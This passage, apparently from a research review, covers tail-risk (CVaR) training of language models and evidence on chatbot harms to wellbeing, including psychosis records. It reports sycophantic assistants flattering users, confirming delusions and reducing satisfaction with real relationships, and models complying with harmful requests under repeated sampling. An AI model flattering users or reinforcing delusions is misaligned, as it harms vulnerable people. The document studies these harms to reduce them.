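This is the earlier formula for protecting latent groups, with the signs reversed because it uses scores instead of losses. The threshold $\eta$ is a trial value for the edge of the tail. At $\eta = 5$, the shortfalls are 4, 3, 1 and 0, which average 0.4 over all 20 conversations. Dividing by 0.2 gives 2, and subtracting that from 5 gives 3. A threshold of 4 gives 2.75 and a threshold of 7 gives 2.5, both less than 3.

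Suppose an update adds half a point to each of the 16 best conversations and takes a point from each of the four worst. The average rises by 0.2, so ordinary training adopts the update. The CVaR falls from 3 to 2, so training on the tail rejects it. To account for the other 16 conversations, a developer can train on a mix of the average and the CVaR. With equal weight on each, the combined score falls by 0.4, so training still rejects the update.

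### How far the tail and the average diverge

Training against the worst conversations would be unnecessary if assistants with good averages always had good tails. *SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) tested 11 models on 901 socially sensitive prompts, many of them designed to reveal bias. Three language models judged each answer for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliability, and the researchers combined these judgments into one risk score per prompt. The tail is the 5% of prompts with the highest risk scores, or about 45 prompts. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two.

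| Model | Average risk | Average risk on the worst 5% of prompts | Share of total risk from the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.158 | 1.69 | 53% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.449 | 3.78 | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.463 | 3.50 | 38% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.154 | 8.40 | 19% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a slightly lower average risk than Gemini 1.5 Pro but a worse tail. They are the only two of the 11 models whose order changes when the models are ranked by the tail instead of the average. Abhishek and colleagues write that models with similar averages can differ more than twofold in the tail, but their figures for whole models contain no such pair. On this evidence, a developer who compared models only by their averages would rarely pick the wrong one.

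A better reason to focus on the worst conversations is that the worst 5% of prompts account for over half of the total risk in the safest model, compared with less than a fifth in the riskiest (last column). If this pattern holds more widely, a larger share of the remaining harm will come from a few conversations as assistants become safer.

The test provides little evidence about people in crisis. Each prompt was a single message with no conversation history and no real user, each model answered once, and a model could lower its measured risk by refusing. The worst 5% is also a wide tail, but 901 prompts are too few to study a much narrower one, since at α = 0.1% the tail would contain less than one case.

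### Turning the tail into a training signal

Training against the tail changes ordinary reinforcement learning in two places:

1. The assistant responds to a batch of prompts.
2. The reward model scores the responses, minus the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model.
3. The developer sets a threshold that separates the worst fraction α from the rest.
4. The assistant updates mainly on the responses below the threshold.

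The standard version of step 4 pushes against a response in proportion to how far below the threshold it scored. With a threshold of 5, the conversation that scored 1 gets a push of 4, the one that scored 2 gets a push of 3, and the 16 conversations above the threshold get none.

The simplest way to set the threshold is to sort the batch and keep the lowest-scoring responses. Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) do this in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, then run an ordinary training update on those responses.

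Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, instead train a small network to predict the threshold for each prompt. When a response scores above the prediction, the threshold moves up by one step, and when a response scores below it, the threshold moves down by $1/\alpha - 1$ steps. At α = 20% that is one step up or four steps down, so the threshold settles where one response in five falls below it. Each point below the threshold then lowers the assistant's reward by five points.

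Training against the worst conversations can also speed up learning about rare users. If a group accounts for 0.2% of conversations and all of those conversations are among the worst 1%, training at α = 1% raises the group's share of the training signal from 0.2% to 20%.

### What the experiments found

Chaudhary and colleagues compared their method, Risk-Averse RLHF, with ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) on GPT-2, a small, very old model. In one task, the model had to continue the opening of a film review in a positive tone. On the most negative openings, the average sentiment score was −1.16 with ordinary RLHF and −0.44 with Risk-Averse RLHF. In two other tasks, the model had to continue a text without toxic language, and its scores on the worst openings rose from 1.69 to 2.06 and from 2.56 to 2.83. The toxicity results are more convincing because the film-review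 scores varied by up to half a point between training runs.

The method didn't seem to lower the average reward. Charts show it scoring higher than ordinary RLHF on easy openings as well as hard ones. When the team lowered α from 40% to 20%, the average reward over 5,000 film-review prompts rose from 1.57 to 1.76, though the model became slightly worse at predicting well-written text. The team repeated the film-review test once on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and the score on the worst openings rose from −1.51 to −1.11.

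These tasks may make the method look more effective than it would be for assistants. A model that learns to turn a harsh review into a kind one can use the same skill on a mild review, so the worst cases and the average improve together. But an assistant that learns to question delusions might also start questioning users who have none, which could make the average conversation worse.

Liu and colleagues found a case where the two goals conflict. They trained models at different values of α, then measured each one on a narrow tail and a broad one. The average over the worst 80% of responses is close to an ordinary average. Their main tests used Pythia-70M, a model smaller than GPT-2, on film reviews, toxic language and safety questions covering 19 kinds of harm.

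| Training | Film reviews, worst 20% | Film reviews, worst 80% | Safety, worst 20% | Safety, worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-Averse RLHF at α = 90% | 0.29 | 0.89 | 5.57 | 8.74 |
| Risk-Averse RLHF at α = 10% | 0.66 | 0.79 | 8.48 | 9.14 |
| One model with adjustable α | 0.67 | 0.90 | 8.54 | 9.19 |

Training on the worst 10% of responses improved both measures on the safety questions and on toxic language. On film reviews, it greatly improved the narrow tail but lowered the broad score from 0.89 to 0.79, although scores there varied by about 0.25 between runs.

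The last row shows the team's contribution, a single model that takes α as an input. The team trained it at five values of α between 10% and 90%, and at values in between, it did about as well as models trained specifically for those values. Telling an untrained model how careful to be worked much worse, scoring only 0.98 on the worst 20% of safety responses. The adjustable model needed about 1% more parameters and 8% more training time than a model with a fixed α.

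A developer could use such a dial to make an assistant more cautious in medical conversations than in creative writing. Turning it down for a person in crisis would again require recognizing that person. There is also no accepted way to choose the setting. Liu and colleagues note that energy research commonly uses values from 10% down to 1%, and they recommend that developers limit how far users can turn the dial toward less caution. Even their smallest training value, 10%, is 50 times the share of vulnerable users in the worked example.

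#### Playing against the strongest replies

*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* applies the idea to a game in which an assistant and a copy of itself answer the same prompt, and a judge estimates how likely people are to prefer one answer to the other. Ordinary training raises the assistant's average chance of winning. The risk-sensitive version gives extra weight to the answers the assistant is likely to lose to, so the assistant can't make up for those losses by beating weak answers more often.

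The experiments used a public dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and harm. A model won on a prompt only if its answer was both preferred and safer. The team then looked at each model's win rate on its worst 12.5% of random prompts:

| Training | Random prompts | Prompts with the most severe harms |
|---|---|---|
| Average win rate | 27.1% | 57.2% |
| CVaR at α = 25% | 36.8% | 56.5% |
| CVaR at α = 12.5% | 30.8% | 56.8% |
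| Entropic risk | 37.1% | 60.9% |

Entropic risk gives every outcome some weight and bad outcomes exponentially more, so it has no sharp threshold. It did best in both columns. CVaR helped on random prompts but not on those with the most severe harms. The narrower α did worse than the wider one on random prompts, possibly because a narrower tail leaves fewer examples to learn from, but the team used only 100 samples and results on those prompts varied by about ten points. Overall, the judge did not prefer the risk-sensitive models' answers significantly less often.

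### Whose tail?

A tail is the worst part of a collection, and developers can choose whether to rank responses to the same prompt, all the conversations in a batch, or users. For vulnerable users, this choice matters more than the value of α.

Liu and colleagues rank responses to one prompt. For each prompt $x$ they take the CVaR over the responses $Y$ that the assistant might give, then average over prompts:

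$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big(r(x,Y)\big)\big],\qquad Y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x).$$

Training against the worst 10% of responses to each prompt catches an assistant that usually answers well but occasionally says something terrible, though not one that reliably confirms one user's delusion. Every response to that user is equally bad, so the worst 10% are no worse than the rest. The formula then averages that user's prompt with everyone else's, which hides the harm.

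Consider two assistants with 1,000 users each. Assistant A gives 999 users responses that score 9, and confirms the delusion of the remaining user every time, which scores 0. Assistant B treats everyone alike, but each response has a one-in-1,000 chance of scoring 0 instead of 9. With α at 0.1%, the results are:

| What the developer measures | A: always fails one user | B: rarely fails anyone |
|---|---|---|
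| Plain average | 8.991 | 8.991 |
| Worst responses to each prompt, averaged over prompts | 8.991 | 0 |
| Worst conversations overall | 0 | 0 |
| Users with the worst average score | 0 | 8.991 |

Only the last two measures capture the case of the user with the delusion. Liu and colleagues say Risk-Averse RLHF also ranks responses to each prompt separately, but the algorithm Chaudhary and colleagues published ranks responses to many prompts together. It is therefore closer to the measure in the third row and would be more likely to flag assistant A.

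Ranking conversations across prompts can, as in group DRO, fill the tail with conversations that score low whatever the assistant does, such as one about a terminal diagnosis. Developers can avoid this by comparing responses to the same prompt, or by ranking conversations by how far they fall short of the best achievable score, if they can estimate that score.

#### From replies to conversations to people

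A ranking of single replies can also miss harm that builds up slowly. An assistant might be a little too agreeable in all 200 replies of a conversation, and the user might end it convinced that their family is poisoning them. If each reply scores 6 out of 10, none comes near the worst 1%, so the developer has to score the conversation as a whole. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) similarly defines the tail over complete sequences of actions, though the work isn't specific to chatbots.

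Dependence can build over months of conversations that each look harmless, so catching it would mean ranking users rather than individual conversations. None of the methods here ranks users, and it isn't obvious how to combine one person's conversations into a single score. Averaging would hide one very bad conversation, since 49 conversations at 9 and one at 0 still average 8.8. Using each person's worst conversation would put heavy users in the tail just because they had more chances for something to go wrong. A follow-up measure of how the person is doing avoids both problems, but it is expensive and can't show which replies caused the harm. Ranking users also requires the developer to link conversations to accounts, which some companies avoid for privacy reasons.

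*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* presents a framework that can cover several tails at once, over prompts, responses, groups and opponents. In the experiments, versions that gave more weight to prompts from the worst-served severity levels, a form of group DRO, scored a few points lower than versions that focused on strong opponents. Developers who use the framework still have to decide which tail contains the harm.

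### Too few bad conversations to learn from

Suppose a developer ranks all conversations and sets α at 0.1%. A batch of 512 conversations then contains about half a tail case on average, and about 60% of batches contain none. A batch would need 20,000 conversations to average 20 tail cases.

Sorting the batch and keeping the lowest score doesn't solve this. The lowest of 512 conversations belongs to the worst 0.1% only about 40% of the time, so the developer trains on roughly the worst 0.2%. A threshold learned over many batches matches the chosen α more closely but makes training uneven. Most batches have no conversation below the threshold, and when one does appear, it counts 1,000 times as much as it would in an ordinary average.

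Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, point out that reinforcement learning directly discourages a bad response only when the model produces it. As the model improves, it produces fewer bad responses, so it has fewer chances to unlearn the ones it could still give.

#### Making bad responses more common

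One remedy is to sample from a worse model. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, alter a model's internal activity to create an unsafe version $q$ that gives harmful responses more often. They then correct for the difference, a technique called importance sampling. If $h(y)$ is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise, the estimated chance of harm from $k$ samples is

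$$\hat P = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x)}{q(y_i\mid x)}\,h(y_i),\qquad y_i\sim q(\cdot\mid x).$$

Suppose the real model gives a certain harmful response once in 10,000 tries and the unsafe version gives it once in ten. Each harmful response from the unsafe version then counts as 0.001 of a case. A sample of 500 responses from the unsafe version would contain about 50 harmful ones, which together count as 0.05 of a case, so the estimated rate for the real model is 0.05/500, or one in 10,000. In tests on open models, estimates of this kind matched the results of brute-force sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

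The same work shows that checking a single response can miss harmful behavior. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer complied harmfully with 1.6% of 313 harmful requests, but after 10,000 tries per request, the model had complied at least once with 74% of them. Innocent-looking changes of wording could also raise the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so testing one version of a message is a poor guide to how the model will treat someone else with the same problem.

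Angell and colleagues measure harm without training it away. Zhao and colleagues do both. While the assistant trains, a second model learns to imitate the assistant's worst responses, sampling from approximately

$$\sigma(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi(y\mid x)\,e^{-\beta r(x,y)}.$$

The factor $\beta$ controls how strongly the sampler favors low-reward responses. With $\beta = 2$, a response that the assistant gives once in 1,000 tries and that scores three points below the others would make up about 29% of the samples. Training then lowers the probability of these samples and raises the average reward as usual.

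In a small demonstration, the team had DistilGPT2, a compact version of GPT-2, complete a short phrase with at most two tokens, so they could calculate the exact chance of offensive words. Ordinary training reduced that chance quickly and then nearly stalled. The new method continued to reduce it, reaching a much lower level with almost the same average reward. Each step of the new method takes about twice as much computation, so the team gave every method the same number of samples and the new one made half as many updates.

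Both techniques can miss harms that the unsafe model doesn't produce. A model built to comply with dangerous requests may rarely write a warm, patient reply that confirms a delusion, so the techniques would usually underestimate the risk of such replies. Both techniques also search for bad responses to a given prompt, not for the rare person to whom the assistant responds badly every time.

Long conversations add another problem, because the corrections for each reply are multiplied together. If the real model were half as likely as the unsafe version to write each of 20 replies, the conversation would count as about a millionth of a case. A few conversations with less extreme corrections could then dominate the estimate. Extending the method to conversations also requires a model of how users reply, which Angell and colleagues propose but haven't tried.

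#### Simulating people in crisis

Simulated users could supply as many crisis conversations as training needs, and they address the right problem, since the shortage is of users in crisis rather than unlucky responses. But the developer would then decide how common crises are in training. If simulated crises make up 10% of the training conversations and α is 1%, the tail may consist entirely of simulated crises. These would probably be the most dramatic ones, because they are the most likely to get low scores, and a real user with subtler symptoms would have no influence on training.

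The developer can restore the real proportions by giving each simulated conversation less weight. If crises make up 0.2% of real conversations and 10% of the training set, each simulated crisis should count as 0.02 of a conversation. Training on many lightly weighted crises, instead of a few that count in full, makes the updates steadier. The correction needs a good estimate of how common crises are, and it doesn't fix unrealistic simulations.

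#### Tightening α gradually

Starting with a small α also means that when the assistant finally handles a hard conversation well, its score rises above the threshold and the response is excluded from training. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls this "blindness to success" and avoids it by starting with α at 100% and gradually lowering it. Chaudhary and colleagues adapted the idea for language models. They train on whole batches at first, then drop the best responses at a constant rate until only the worst fraction α remains.

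With batches of 512, the last stage trains on 103 responses at a time if the final α is 20%, but on only one if it is 0.1%. Lowering α gradually helps training get started but still leaves too few cases at the end. Early training also optimizes the ordinary average, so the assistant may pick up habits that suit most users but harm a few. Those habits may remain if the developer stops before α gets small.

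*Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* combines the schedule with a search for the starting conditions that lead to the worst results, and samples those more often. For an assistant, this could mean drawing more conversations from the topics with the lowest scores so far. The search can only use failures that have already occurred, so it might keep returning to known problem areas and miss a new one.

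#### When the worst scores are mistakes

Even with enough cases, a small α magnifies the judge's errors. Suppose the judge gives its lowest score to the 0.1% of conversations that are terrible and, by mistake, to another 0.1%. These mistakes would hardly affect an ordinary average, but at α = 0.1% they would make up about half of the conversations the assistant learns from.

Ni and Lai analyzed this problem for a learner that compares outcomes in pairs, where an adversary can reverse some of the answers. Their bound on how much the learner loses has two main parts. The part due to ordinary randomness is proportional to $1/\sqrt{\alpha}$, and the part due to reversed answers to $1/\alpha$. Lowering α from 10% to 0.1% therefore multiplies the first part by 10 and the second by 100.

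Their remedy gives less weight to comparisons the learner is still very uncertain about, because a false answer there does the most damage. It reduced losses under four kinds of simulated attack. But in an assistant's training data, the most unfamiliar comparisons would include many from people in crisis, so the rule could also reduce the influence of the users the developer was trying to protect.

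## What chatbots do to the average user's wellbeing

The case for keeping the ordinary training objective depends on how much the average user gains from an assistant, because changing the training could reduce those gains. Randomized trials are the best way to measure the gains, since people who choose to confide in a chatbot may already be lonelier than people who don't.

The trials cover general assistants such as ChatGPT, companion apps such as Character.AI, and clinical chatbots built to deliver treatment. Results for one kind of product may not hold for another, even though people use them for some of the same things. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,028 UK adults for *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* and found that a third had used AI for companionship or emotional support in the past year. Most had used a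 general assistant, and only 5% a companion app.

### General assistants

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the full results of the 28-day trial that OpenAI and MIT ran with 981 people. Participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

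On average, participants became very slightly less lonely and socialized slightly less. Everyone in the trial had ChatGPT, with no group going without it for comparison, so it may not have caused either change. The researchers mention holidays and the time of year as other possible explanations. Differences between the assigned groups were small too. Voice users ended 0.03 to 0.04 points less lonely than text users on a scale from 1 to 4, and people given personal topics ended 0.03 points lonelier than those who chose their own. These figures adjust for time spent chatting, which depended on the assigned voice and topic, so they aren't purely randomized comparisons.

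In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 ChatGPT users in the United States to give up AI assistants for either one day or 14 days. Most used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group, and the 14-day group also saw more people in person and felt better supported. Emotional state and broader wellbeing didn't change significantly. Two weeks after the experiment, when everyone could use AI again, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations.

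An effect of 0.10 is small. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who had given up AI for two weeks would be less lonely about 53% of the time. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% range of roughly 0.01 to 0.19. More people dropped out of the one-day group (26%) than the 14-day group (14%), although the results were similar when the researchers adjusted for this. The same average could result from everyone becoming slightly less lonely, or from 5% of people improving by two standard deviations while nobody else changed.

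Other trials compared different ways of using an assistant. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 UK adults talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about either their hobbies or a problem with their health, career or relationships. About three-quarters of those who discussed a problem later said they had followed the advice. The group that discussed problems had slightly lower wellbeing than the hobby group right after the conversation, and no different wellbeing two to three weeks later.

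Kirk's team tested whether a friendlier assistant is better for people's wellbeing. They altered the internal activity of Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, to make it act more or less like a friend, and had participants talk to it every weekday for four weeks. The friendlier versions made no difference to emotional health compared with the colder ones (0.00 standard deviations, with a 95% range of −0.05 to 0.05) and no significant difference to social health. Participants assigned to discuss emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those assigned to discuss politics.

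People rated the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale in the first session, but only 4 points more by the twentieth. A developer who trains on ratings of first conversations would overestimate how much people will enjoy a friendly assistant later. For every 23 people who talked to a friendlier version instead of a colder one, about one additional person came to like the assistant less while growing sadder at the end of each week's conversations. Kirk and colleagues treat this pattern as a sign of dependency, though it isn't a clinical diagnosis.

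*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) found a similar conflict between what people like and what helps them. In a three-week study of 1,364 US adults, people who discussed personal problems with a sycophantic version of GPT-4o were less satisfied with their real social interactions than people who used a neutral version (5.51 versus 5.70 on average on a seven-point scale, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations). Emotional wellbeing didn't differ between the groups. Yet when 500 other people tried sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions, 55% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one.

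None of these trials found a clear, lasting gain in wellbeing from a general assistant. But most compared one kind of chatbot use with another, so they couldn't detect a benefit common to both. The trials also measured mood, loneliness and relationships, and mostly missed practical benefits such as learning something or finishing a job application. Zhao and colleagues found no significant change in hours worked, but hours don't measure how much people got done. Their study also left out anyone who valued AI too much to give it up for $40 a week.

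In the worked example, if the helped users had each gained less than about 0.4 points instead of one, the change would have lowered average wellbeing. The trials by Kirk's and Ibrahim's teams suggest that a developer could make an assistant somewhat less warm and flattering without lowering average wellbeing much.

### Companion apps and clinical chatbots

Companion apps may help with loneliness in the short term. Fang and colleagues cite several studies in which chatbots reduced loneliness, including research on AI companions by De Freitas and colleagues.

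The evidence over longer periods is less favorable but also weaker. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed US users of Character.AI and found that sustained use of chatbots for companionship predicted lower wellbeing, apparently because users spent less time with other people. The researchers didn't assign anyone to use the app, so people whose social lives were already shrinking may have turned to it more. Only 439 participants (37%) returned for the second survey, and 108 of them had stopped using chatbots.

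Clinical chatbots have shown larger benefits. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau (2025) tested Therabot, a chatbot that experts had trained for therapy, on 210 adults who had depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that symptoms fell by an average of 51% among Therabot users diagnosed with depression.

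But the control group also improved. According to the National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, scores on a 27-point depression questionnaire fell by 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 points without it. The difference of 3.5 points is about 0.6 standard deviations of the change in scores, several times the effects in the assistant trials. Some of the difference may come from receiving attention or expecting to improve, and Heinz and colleagues call for a trial in which the control group gets a comparable activity.

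Staff also supervised Therabot, stepping in 15 times over safety concerns and correcting its replies 13 times. Heinz told Dartmouth that no generative AI agent was ready to work fully autonomously in mental health. The trial is therefore poor evidence about ChatGPT, which people with the same conditions use without staff monitoring their conversations.

Other clinical results are harder to interpret. Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, studied 299 US adults with at least moderate depression or anxiety. Depression symptoms fell by an average of 0.93 standard deviations within ten weeks, but the study had no control group, and people often seek help when they feel worst and would have improved anyway. Despite this large average drop, 57% of participants didn't respond to the treatment.

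*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) tested Flourish, a wellbeing app, against a control group with university students. The standardized effects were tiny, at 0.03 for loneliness and 0.04 for belonging. Benefits may also shrink outside trials, because people use digital mental health tools much less in everyday life (*I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, 2026).

### Heavy, long-standing and lonely users

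Studies disagree about heavy use. In the 28-day trial, people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended up lonelier, socialized less and became more dependent on it, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. Phang and colleagues found significant changes in socializing and dependence among the heaviest users. But participants chose how long to talk beyond the daily minimum, and those having a lonely month may have talked longer.

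The Stanford-led team found that when people stopped using ChatGPT, their loneliness fell by about the same amount whatever their daily use had been. If hours of use caused the loneliness, heavy users should have benefited most. Loneliness fell more among people with older ChatGPT accounts, possibly because they had stopped asking friends and colleagues for help, however briefly they used ChatGPT each day.

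The two studies also covered different amounts of use. Participants in the 28-day trial averaged about five minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged 28 minutes. The Stanford-led study required at least 15 minutes of ChatGPT use a day. The effect of time might level off as use increases. The findings also concern different outcomes. In the 28-day trial, time was most strongly linked to dependence, while the Stanford-led study compared loneliness in light and heavy users.

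There is little evidence that lonely people fare much worse on average. In the 28-day trial, people who started lonely usually ended lonely, but their scores moved slightly toward the average, as extreme scores tend to do on a second measurement. Personal conversations seemed to further reduce socializing among people who already socialized little, but Ibrahim's team found no sign that sycophancy had a larger effect on people with weaker social networks. These comparisons concern small changes in ordinary users and can't show who is at risk of a psychotic episode or a suicide attempt.

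### Harms too rare for a trial to find

People at the greatest risk are often missing from trials. Hull's team excluded people with psychotic disorders, active suicidal thoughts or severe substance use. Studies of general assistants can lose people in crisis through their recruitment and completion rules, or give participants protections that ordinary users don't have.

| Study | Who could take part | What could hide severe harm |
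|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | US adults fluent in English | Excluded anyone who missed the daily task three days in a row; 1,558 of the 2,539 people enrolled aren't in the results |
| Zhao and colleagues | US adults who used ChatGPT at least 15 minutes a day | Left out people unwilling to stop, who may include the most dependent |
| Luettgau and colleagues | UK adults, with no clinical group | Replaced potentially harmful replies before participants saw them |
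| Kirk and colleagues | UK adults who passed attention checks | Monitored participants' welfare and gave them a button to report harm |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | US adults on a paid research platform | Lasted three weeks, with at most 20 turns per conversation |

Even a trial with no exclusions would be too small to rule out rare harms. If a harm affects a fraction $p$ of users, the chance that none of $n$ participants suffers it is $(1-p)^n$. With 981 participants, this chance is 5% when $p$ is about 0.003, so a trial of that size with no cases is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 in 1,000. Luettgau and colleagues cite an estimate of 800 million users for GPT-4o, and 3 in 1,000 of them would be 2.4 million people.

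If a harm affects 1 in 10,000 users, a trial would need about 30,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. One case wouldn't show that the assistant caused it, because some people would have had a crisis anyway. Researchers would have to compare people who use the assistant with people who don't. The more common the event is without the assistant, the larger those groups must be. The table gives the size needed for an 80% chance of detecting one extra case per 10,000 people, at the usual 5% significance level.

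| How often the event happens anyway | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| Almost never | 79,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 235,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6 million |
| 7 in 100 | 102 million |

The last row is close to the result of Luettgau's trial, where 6–8% of people in each group developed clinically worse symptoms of depression or anxiety. That trial could also have missed far more common harms. If its nine groups were equal in size, the margin of error on the difference between the advice and hobby groups was about three percentage points.

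Only the largest developers have enough users for a comparison on this scale. They already try new models on random samples of users, and could extend those tests to hundreds of thousands or millions of people who agree to take part. They would need to count specific, serious events, such as psychiatric admissions, using hospital records or independent follow-up. Thumbs-up ratings and voluntary surveys wouldn't be enough, because they would miss people who are in the hospital or have died.

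A trial could be much smaller if it enrolled only people at high risk. Suppose an assistant causes a crisis in 1 in 10,000 users, all of them among the 0.2% who are vulnerable, which makes the rate in that group 1 in 20. If another 1 in 20 would have had the same crisis anyway, about 430 people in each arm of the trial would be enough to detect the difference. Researchers couldn't ethically assign people to an assistant they expected to be harmful, but they could compare the current assistant with one they believed was safer, with clinicians ready to step in. That supervision might prevent some of the harm being measured.

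## How common and how severe the harms are

Trials are too small to measure rare harms, so the evidence comes from other sources. AI companies have counted warning signs in users' conversations, psychiatrists have searched patients' records, and researchers have read the chat logs of people who say a chatbot harmed them. None of these methods directly measures how many people an assistant made worse off.

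### Warning signs in conversations

OpenAI published estimates for ChatGPT in October 2025. The last column of the table applies them to the 1.2 billion weekly users that OpenAI has since reported, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026).

| Warning sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week, at 1.2 billion users |
|---|---|---|---|
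| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 840,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.8 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.8 million |

These estimates of the number of people are rough because the rates are more than a year old and someone with several accounts or devices may count as more than one user. Some people also show more than one sign, so the total could be between 1.8 million and 4.4 million. For suicide, the share of users includes only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes hints and suicidal thoughts.

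A weekly rate also doesn't show how many people have a crisis over a year. If each episode of psychosis or mania lasted two weeks and nobody had more than one, a weekly rate of 0.07% would mean that about 1.8% of regular users had an episode during the year.

Detection errors can make the estimates too high or too low. Suppose 0.05% of users show signs of psychosis or mania. A detector that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 0.03% of everyone else would give a rate of 0.07%, and over 40% of its flags would be false alarms. If the true rate were 0.14%, a detector that made no false alarms but missed half the real cases would also give 0.07%. OpenAI says it has to accept some false alarms to find a useful share of real cases.

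False alarms can be common even in troubled conversations. Moore and colleagues used a language model to search the logs of 19 people who had reported psychological harm. It flagged 133 messages as expressing violent thoughts, but the researchers checked each one and confirmed only 82.

Anthropic's figures are rates per conversation, not per person. Of the 1.5 million Claude conversations that Sharma and colleagues classified, about one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. Fewer than one in 1,000 had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs about reality, and even fewer had severe potential to distort the user's values or actions. At those rates, 100 million conversations would include about 330,000 with a severely vulnerable user and up to 100,000 that could seriously distort someone's beliefs. Both potential distortion and distortion that seemed to have happened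 were generally more common when the user was more vulnerable.

The problem may also have grown. Among conversations that Claude users rated, the share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. The researchers don't know why, but different people may have started leaving ratings, or users may have come to trust AI more.

#### From warning signs to harm

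A person who shows a warning sign may get a good response, and a person who gets a bad one may come to no harm. The number of people seriously harmed each week is roughly

$$H = N \times v \times b \times c,$$

where $N$ is the number of weekly users, $v$ is the share in danger, $b$ is the chance that someone in danger gets a harmful response, and $c$ is the chance that the response makes them seriously worse. Only the first two have published estimates. OpenAI reported how much the rate of poor responses fell in live traffic, but not the rate itself.

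For psychosis and mania, $N \times v$ is about 840,000. If $b$ is 1% and $c$ is one in 1,000, about eight people are seriously harmed each week. If both are 10%, the number is 8,400.

This uncertainty affects the argument about averages. The worked example assumed that all of the vulnerable 0.2% were badly harmed, which lowered the average by 0.4 points. The real share of users in danger seems to be about that large, but if only one in 100 of them were harmed that badly, the average would fall by 0.004 points. Someone who cares only about the average would then have little reason to change the training objective.

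### Psychiatric records

Researchers in Denmark searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for mentions of chatbots. They found 38 patients whose chatbot use seemed to have made their illness worse, according to Aarhus University's *New research*. Worsened delusions were the most common problem, followed by suicidal thoughts or self-harm and eating disorders.

That is 0.07% of the patients. The match with OpenAI's figure for psychosis and mania is a coincidence, because this figure is a share of psychiatric patients over almost three years and OpenAI's is a share of all users in one week. Only 126 patients had notes that mentioned chatbots, and 30% of those patients showed apparent harm. Neither percentage gives the risk for a patient who uses a chatbot, because staff didn't routinely ask about chatbots and may have been more likely to write about one when something had gone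 wrong. The notes also described 32 patients who seemed to use chatbots constructively, for example to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely.

Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who leads the research group, told Aarhus University that these cases are only "the tip of the iceberg." Records can miss harm even when a clinician knows about the chatbot. *The Parallel Consultation*, a 2026 literature review, notes that some patients disclose that they use a chatbot but don't disclose what they have told it. Mentions of harmful use rose over time in the Danish records, but Østergaard thinks part of the increase came from staff becoming more aware of chatbots.

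A study at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee looked specifically at psychosis. *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting* covers records from December 2022 to April 2026. The researchers found 73 patients with psychosis whose notes mentioned AI in a relevant way:

- 28 had what the researchers judged to be "AI psychosis," a descriptive label and not an established diagnosis.
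- 17 had used AI with no apparent effect on their illness.
- 28 had delusions about AI, but their notes didn't show that they had talked to a chatbot.

The last group shows why a delusion about AI is weak evidence that a chatbot caused it. People with psychosis have long built delusions around new technology. For example, Moore and colleagues cite a 1919 account of patients who believed a machine was controlling them.

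The researchers judged that AI had mainly amplified an existing condition in 18 of the 28 patients with "AI psychosis." Yet 17 of the 28 were in their first psychotic episode, a much higher share than in the other two groups. Most cases came after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. The researchers point to that model's sycophancy, but many more people were also using chatbots by then.

### Young adults at risk of psychosis

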